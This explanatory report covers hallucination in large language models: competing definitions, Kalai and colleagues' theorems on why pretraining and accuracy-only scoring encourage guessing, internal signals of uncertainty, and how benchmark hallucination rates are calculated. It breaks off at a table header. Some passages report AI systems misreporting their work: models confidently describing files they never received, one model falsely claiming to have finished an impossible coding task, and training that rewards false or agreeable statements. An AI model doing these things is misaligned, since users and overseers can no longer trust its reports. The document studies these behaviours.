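# Hallucinated content in large language models and its consequences for universities and the public sector

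## What hallucination means

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that developers train on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Some of what they produce is false but looks no different from the rest. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three titles and years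 were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a single chatbot that gave three different titles for the dissertation and three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong.

### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its answer one piece at a time, where each piece is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next piece based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different dissertation title each time.

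Choosing the most probable next word often produces a true sentence. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, gives the example "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a harder example, "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The probable continuation is a date. Even if the correct date never appeared in the training text, the program can still produce a wrong one that reads just as fluently.

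Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and also aims to reduce falsehoods. The model still produces some, partly because common tests reward guessing more than leaving a question unanswered.

A model's training text ends at some date, so the model lacks facts that emerged later. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds documents or search results and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. A user who attaches a report and asks for a summary does something similar by hand.

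A model can also decline to answer or reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. None of the models in the dissertation test searched the web, and none abstained. Newer models did no better with an obscure abbreviation, though a careful human assistant would have asked where it came from. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude said it was an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

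### Two standards

A hallucination is plausible content that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the separate histories of these two standards, truth and support from a source. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers in automatic summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning widened to include fluent statements that are false about the world.

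The two standards require a checker to consult different sources. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a company whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. In a model's summary of the article, the company beat expectations. A checker needs only the article to find this error. In their next example, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. There is no document to compare with the model's answer, so the checker has to consult the record of the prize.

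The standards sometimes conflict. Suppose a user gives a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might well count the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should specify what counts as true and which source prevails when two conflict.

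*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, instead defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data ("extrinsic") or with the user's input ("intrinsic"). It treats whether the output is true about the world as a separate problem, which it calls factuality.

Bang and colleagues' examples show how far their definition departs from ordinary usage. In one, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That was false by late 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they count it as a hallucination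 because it contradicts the document. In a third, a model describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, which is a hallucination under any definition.

They have two reasons for this. First, judging whether a claim about the world is true requires an outside authority, which may change over time or be controversial, whereas consistency with the training data and the input is, at least in principle, fixed. Second, the remedies differ. A model that abstains more often will hallucinate less without gaining any knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. Bang and colleagues therefore object to two much-cited surveys, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which list factual error as one type of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses Bang and colleagues' definition in its experiments.

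This definition is hard to apply because almost nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues call the data "often opaque" and use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that the major models have trained on it. Their definition also excludes any falsehood that appears in the training text, so a model that repeats a popular myth from that text has not hallucinated. This may suit an engineer who wants to know which part of the system failed, but it is almost useless to an official checking a draft briefing. The broader definition, which covers falsehood about the world as well as unfaithfulness to a document, suits the official much better, but two hallucination rates published under it may measure quite different things.

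Researchers also disagree about the last words of the definition, "stated as if it were true". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, though only four said their own paper had done so. On this view, a model that declines to answer, or that gives a wrong answer while expressing doubt, has not hallucinated. The distinction matters because a reader is more likely to check "I am not sure, but perhaps 2002" than a bare "2002".

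### The quarrel over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception with no outside cause, but a language model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews objections to borrowing the term and cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch, writing from psychiatry and public health, call for a more precise metaphor. Confabulation is the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that people who confabulate do not intend to deceive and typically believe what they are saying. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate of people with mental disorders. However, researchers already use it in two different senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic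 entropy* reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names a drug's target correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, while Kim and colleagues reserve it for answers that stay wrong however one rephrases the question. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow preferred "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without regard for truth, arguing that a program that only predicts the next word has no such regard. Routledge, a political theorist at Liverpool, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. He adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps to find north by following the magnetic field, and that a blanket insult does not teach students to tell good output from bad. Although "hallucination" is an imperfect word, most of the evidence uses it.

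### The errors a user meets

Many errors that cause trouble in universities and public offices involve references. A fabricated reference has a title that matches no existing work. A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the author, year, journal or DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to a published work). An unsupported citation names a real work, perhaps with every detail correct, but the work does not say what the writer cites it for.

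A model can also hallucinate without citing a reference. It may invent a quotation and attribute it to a real person or document, or invent a fact or figure, like the investment fund above. It may also describe a file it never read. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, lists the usual causes: an upload fails, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, a long file gets cut off, or a link leads to a login page. Often the model receives no error message and bases its summary on the request, the file name and the general pattern of such documents. The essay carries the byline of the model Claude, so it is more useful for finding evidence than as evidence itself. It cites OpenAI's own tests, in which the testers removed images and the model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the later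 GPT-5.

The following paragraph from a policy brief is an illustration. The town of Eastmere and every person, work and number in it are invented.

> (1) Harrow and Lindqvist (2021), in "Fare-Free Buses and Truancy in Mid-Sized Towns", found that free bus travel for under-18s cut truancy by a fifth. (2) Okafor (2019), in "Who Rides When Buses Are Free?" (Journal of Town Policy), reported similar gains. (3) Denholm's 2022 review of town budgets shows that such schemes pay for themselves within two years. (4) Eastmere's transport director told the council in May that "every empty seat is a lesson missed". (5) Truancy costs the town £4.3 million a year. (6) The attached survey shows strong support among parents of all ages.

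| Sentence | Kind of error | What is wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fabricated reference | Nobody wrote this study | A search for the exact title finds nothing |
| 2 | Corrupted reference | Okafor's article exists, but it came out in 2017 in another journal | The publisher's page shows the real details |
| 3 | Unsupported citation | Denholm's review covers what the schemes cost and never mentions savings | Reading the review |
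| 4 | Invented quotation | The director spoke in May but did not use these words | The minutes or the recording |
| 5 | Invented figure | Nobody has calculated this cost | A search for the figure's origin leads to no report or dataset |
| 6 | Account of a file the model never read | The upload failed, and the survey did not ask parents their age | Opening the survey and comparing |

Sentence 3 is probably the most dangerous of these because its title, author and year are all correct, so a colleague who only confirms that the review exists will accept it. Errors can also occur together. In sentence 1, the "fifth" is invented along with the study, since a study that does not exist cannot have measured anything. Asking the model whether it read the survey does little to check sentence 6, because the reply comes from the same process that produced the summary.

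### Deception and outdated facts

A lie requires an intention to deceive, but a model can give a wrong dissertation title without one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates arbitrary errors from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, meaning that training has favoured the false statement because it scored well. It also separates out errors that a model repeats consistently because the training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. All three can produce the same false sentence, and a reader has to check it in the same way. The distinction matters more to developers, because a fix for random guessing will not necessarily correct a falsehood that training has rewarded.

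The boundary between hallucination and deception is blurred when the false statement concerns the model's own work. A summary of a missing file, for example, implies that the model read it. Hetzscholdt's essay uses the term "deception rate" for the missing-image tests and cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Whether "deception" is the right word seems to depend on whether the model had any sign that the file was missing or the task undone. A model usually has no such sign when an upload fails silently, but it may have plenty when a task is impossible.

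An outdated fact is a different fault from a hallucination. The Tokyo answer was correct when the model's training text ended but is now out of date. A test that marks answers against today's facts will reasonably score it as an error, but the remedy is a newer source, and a user who knows when the training text ends can often foresee the problem. A model asked who runs a ministry may name the previous minister, who can be found in an earlier edition of the government's directory. If it names somebody who never held the post, the answer is a hallucination.

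## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

The fullest explanation of why models hallucinate comes from Kalai and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Post-training could remove many of these falsehoods, they argue, but developers compare their models on tests that reward guessing, since a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and is more disputed.

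### Judging a sentence and writing one

A model assigns a probability to any piece of text, for example "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". Any model can therefore be used to classify text as valid or erroneous by setting a probability threshold. Text with a probability above the threshold counts as valid, and all other text counts as an error.

Kalai and colleagues imagine an exam for this judge. Half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Their theorem connects the exam to the model's own writing. The share of errors in what a pretrained model writes is at least about twice the share of exam items that it misjudges. In full, Theorem 1 reads:

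err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is false.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misjudgement rate on the exam ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of false ones, among all plausible texts. The judge's line sits at a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. Take all the texts above the line. δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from that group and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

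The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Half of the test consists of |E| equally weighted falsehoods, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates each accepted falsehood with a probability more than twice its weight in the test.

The judge can also wrongly reject a true text. Suppose true statements below the line make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the exam. A well-calibrated model also places about 30% of its own output below the line. Each text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false, which is again twice the 15% of the exam that the judge gets wrong in this way.

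The formula can be applied to a person whose birthday was not in the model's training data, counting only statements that give her a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The model has no information about her birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the line at 1/364. The judge therefore rejects all 365 dates. It is right about the false half of the exam but wrong about the true half, so it misjudges 50% of the statements. No date is above the line, so δ is zero. The error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is consistent with this bound.

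The theorem constrains models that are well calibrated, in the sense that a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the program is badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero.

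Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models. If a model gave too much probability to all the outputs it rated above a given threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would make that correction. OpenAI's preprint reprints plots in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because a finished assistant should abstain in places where ordinary text would supply a date, and so should depart from the statistics of that text.

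### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can judge spellings that were not in that text, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photographs. Given millions of labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program could learn to predict them.

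Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts, such as birthdays, a model has missed by using a method from Alan Turing. In a training text that mentions birthdays ten times, for example, five mentions might be of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two private citizens'. Two of the ten mentions concern a birthday that appears only once, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will concern somebody new, whose birthday the model cannot have learned. The paper's second bound follows from this estimate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

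The exact version subtracts some corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once (the "singleton rate"), N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, so the round figure of 20% applies only to very large collections.

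It is easy to misread this as a claim that models forget what they have seen once. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues construct an ideal learner that memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear once. It still errs at roughly the singleton rate, because it has to guess at answers that never appeared. The facts seen once serve as a gauge of the facts not seen at all. (A real model may also learn them badly, which would make matters worse.)

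This explains why models rarely get a capital city wrong. Every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound allows a perfect score. The same is true of Einstein's birthday. A model is more likely to get a birthday wrong if the person is mentioned publicly only in an obituary, and Kalai and colleagues expect the same of one-off details in the notes of a town meeting. People who ask a chatbot about local government may therefore encounter such errors.

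Hallucinated references to obscure papers are harder to explain by rarity in the training text. Academics publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, and few titles should appear only once in the training text. Yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Statisticians call this problem a poor model, and letter counting is a simpler example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted one. Repetition in the training text therefore lowers the risk that a model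 will hallucinate a reference, but does not remove it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies and again found more hallucination where more facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40% in one of these models, T5-Small. In two others, both versions of GPT-2, the repetition helped only when it came early in training, and it reduced hallucination by 8–10%.

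These results support the direction of the effect, but not a precise figure for a commercial chatbot. Miao and Kearns did not try to fit the formula exactly because they found that the size of the effect varied with the type of model and the data. Kalai and Vempala, who had proved an earlier version of the bound, reviewed the paper.

The mathematics also depends on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text and expect the mistakes in real text to increase hallucination.

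### Why guessing wins

Post-training reduces hallucination but can also encourage models to agree with people. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that post-training often optimises for answers that human raters like, and that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues put more emphasis on the tests developers use to choose between models.

Most of those tests report accuracy, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60 with no false statements. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right, and ranks higher with a score of 64, despite making 36 false statements.

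OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so o4-mini had the higher accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the original comparison because it abstained more.

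Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply may get a 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, designs and methods, so a technique that reduces falsehoods but lowers accuracy by a few points may never reach the public.

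Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c) × L points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

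| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

At L = 3, a model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and does better to abstain. An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining, here 0.75 points. (The preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

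### Stating the rules in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A student guesses more freely when she knows that wrong answers aren't penalized, but an ordinary test question doesn't tell a model how errors will be scored. If the question stated the penalty, the same model could guess on a quiz and hold back on a question about the load limit of a lift.

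They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. In the baseline, each model simply answered the questions. In the comparison, each model answered twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. (Some detection software works on a similar principle.) The table shows average scores with and without this check, both when the question stated the scoring rule and when it didn't.

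| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The "Unstated, L = 0" column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it reduces errors in all four models. With the rules stated, the check improves every score. Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even when told the rule, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on all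 4,326 questions.

Where the stated rule was "never abstain", the check could not make the model abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the "Stated, L = 0" column therefore come from a somewhat different procedure. A more important limitation is that they tested only finished models and did not train any. The experiment shows that stated rules would make one known remedy look good on a scoreboard. It seems plausible that developers who adopted such scoreboards would end up with more truthful models, but the experiment did not test this.

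A model can also abstain more often without abstaining on the right questions. In all cases but one, the models in the study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies the same stated rules to open models, whose files anyone can download. In one condition, the model gives an answer, estimates the chance that the answer is right, and then chooses whether to submit it. A tester can compare that estimate with the threshold to see whether the choice followed the rule.

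### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

The incentive account depends on a model having some usable sign of its own uncertainty, because without one it could not learn from any scoring rule when to abstain. Researchers look for such signs in the numbers a model computes between reading a question and replying.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described a circuit that suppresses "I don't know" when a name is familiar to the model. On this account, false answers are a particular risk with names that are only partly familiar. The name of a scholar with a handful of papers may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model has stored too little about her to answer correctly.

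Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported something similar that year in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found one internal feature that was more active for films, songs, cities and basketball players the model could answer questions about, and another that was more active for those it could not. When they artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all questions about unknown names, and when they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a player who does not exist.

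Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the forcing on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. But the forcing pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary questions. When they set it to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Che and Li also compared questions that used a familiar name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", with the same questions using a rare alias, "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the familiar name. Copying only the "known" feature into the alias question did not raise accuracy, while copying the model's whole internal state at that point raised it by 10.6 points. That state evidently contains information about familiarity, but these two features carry little of it. Che and Li did not test Claude, so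 Anthropic's circuit may still work as described. Their result is a reason not to assume that a model normally uses a feature as a switch just because researchers can.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured whether ten open models leaned towards an answer or towards a phrase such as "I don't know" just before the first word of each reply. The lean matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the lean towards answering was stronger for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. However, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

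They traced this tendency to typically about 5% of each model's components. Those in the earlier layers build up a push towards answering. Later ones push towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse it. A small extra program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often, which suggests that the models contain more information about their limits than they use. However, the questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary facts. A model may be less able to detect that it lacks the answer when one exists, as with an obscure person's birthday.

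*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures how readily Gemma 3 27B guesses. The model made more errors when its confidence was lower, and it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. By the formula above, that is the right threshold for abstaining if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points. It is much too low for a reader who would lose far more from a false reference than she would gain from a true one.

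Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they lack the facts. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a panel of models was asked about people. Some often declined, especially for little-known names, while others always produced a confident biography. All models lack some facts, so these differences suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model abstains.

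### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Some proofs appear to show that hallucination cannot be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, and show that no model can avoid it on every possible input. Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. It starts with a list of all possible models and supposes a world where the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the list, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

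This argument does not show how often users would ask a question that the model must get wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors must remain somewhere among infinitely many inputs, but proves that their probability can be made as small as one likes, given good enough training data and a suitable method. It does not claim that anyone could assemble such data in practice. It argues that if hallucinations trouble users, the cause is the data or the method, not a law of computation.

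Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. Their preprint describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" would presumably count as a failure whenever a true answer exists, so the two groups partly disagree about what "hallucination" means. For a civil servant who needs a figure, "I don't know" is far better than an invented number, and a definition that treats them alike is of little use.

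A program that answers only from a database can avoid hallucination, but it is useless for most of what people ask. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the preprint, said in a talk in December 2025 that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. Current models are well short of that. GPT-5-mini abstained on nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions and answered another fifth incorrectly.

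### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account outright. They argue that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tracks which words occur together and has no contact with the world the words describe. Where the training text is thin, it fills the gap with words that fit. It cannot abstain because it must always produce a next word, and its probabilities reflect how common a phrase is, not whether a statement is true. They say better scoring might change the style of the output, but only an outside check can stop the falsehoods. They report that their own checking system, the Licensing Oracle, prevented all false answers in their experiments by testing each claim against a structured body of facts and blocking those that failed.

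Part of this is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which also predicts fabrication where the training text is sparse. The claim that a model cannot abstain is much weaker. "I don't know" is itself text that a model can produce, and the models in the SimpleQA study produced it more often when the stated threshold rose. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection. They argue that abstention is just another learned pattern, which a model cannot apply where it is warranted because it has no internal sign of its own ignorance. The measurements by Nguyen and colleagues count against that, since the ten models' tendency to abstain distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, though imperfectly. An outside check is still valuable, but it can confirm only what is in its body of facts, and no body of facts covers everything a researcher or an official might ask about.

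The mathematician Wei Xing, writing in *The Conversation*, raises a different objection, that commercial incentives as well as tests encourage models to guess. Users want confident answers to any question, and working out whether an answer is safe to give takes more computing than giving it. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both, but checking would still cost more. On this view, a company that fixed its tests would still have commercial reasons to sell a model that guesses. OpenAI maintains that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply report that, whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answers are. But the check in the SimpleQA study needed two answers and a comparison for every question, which gives Xing's argument some support.

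Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when given a stated rule may not do so on ordinary requests. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always work either. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave the researchers three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday despite that instruction.

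## How often models get facts wrong

OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, got about 1% of facts wrong on a test called LongFact. On HalluHard, a test published in February 2026, the standard GPT-5 model failed about 72% of the time. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, which are compatible because the tests measure different things. LongFact covers long answers on well-documented topics, while HalluHard uses hard questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and mostly checks whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. Published rates also vary with what the model may consult and, most confusingly, with what the testers divide the number of errors by.

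### One set of answers, three rates

Many of the rates quoted in the press come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly. The rate therefore describes only the remaining questions, which the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. The following example uses two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions.

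| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Declined | 16 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 29% (24 of 84) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 60% (24 of 40) | 9% (5 of 55) |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 36 | 40 |

Fewer than three in ten of the bold model's answers are false, but someone who reads that it has a hallucination rate of 60% may well conclude that six in ten are. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false, and that the model was still among the most accurate tested. For someone reading a model's answer, the most useful of the three measures is the share of attempted questions it gets wrong, but headlines rarely use it.

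The net score in the last row is the test's main result. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer (the penalty of L = 1 from the previous section) and ranges from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in the first round of testing, in 2025.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones (about 24 instead of 22), so the net score stayed level. The nine-point rise in the rate makes the change look much worse, partly because the rate is calculated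 only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

### Hard questions from memory

AA-Omniscience is deliberately difficult. A program writes its questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and business, and is designed to produce questions that only an expert could answer. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Another model marks the answers.

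The models answer without documents or web search. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The current version of the test, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

OpenAI's newest models often guess under these conditions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Both figures are for maximum effort (effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies). Google's Gemini 4 models guess far less often. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Those two numbers imply that Fable gave wrong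 answers to about 12 of every 100 questions, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%, though rounding could move that by six points either way.

The table below gives the more useful shares, calculated the same way. The share of wrong answers leaves out partially correct ones.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Share of its answers that were wrong |
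|---|---|---|---|---|
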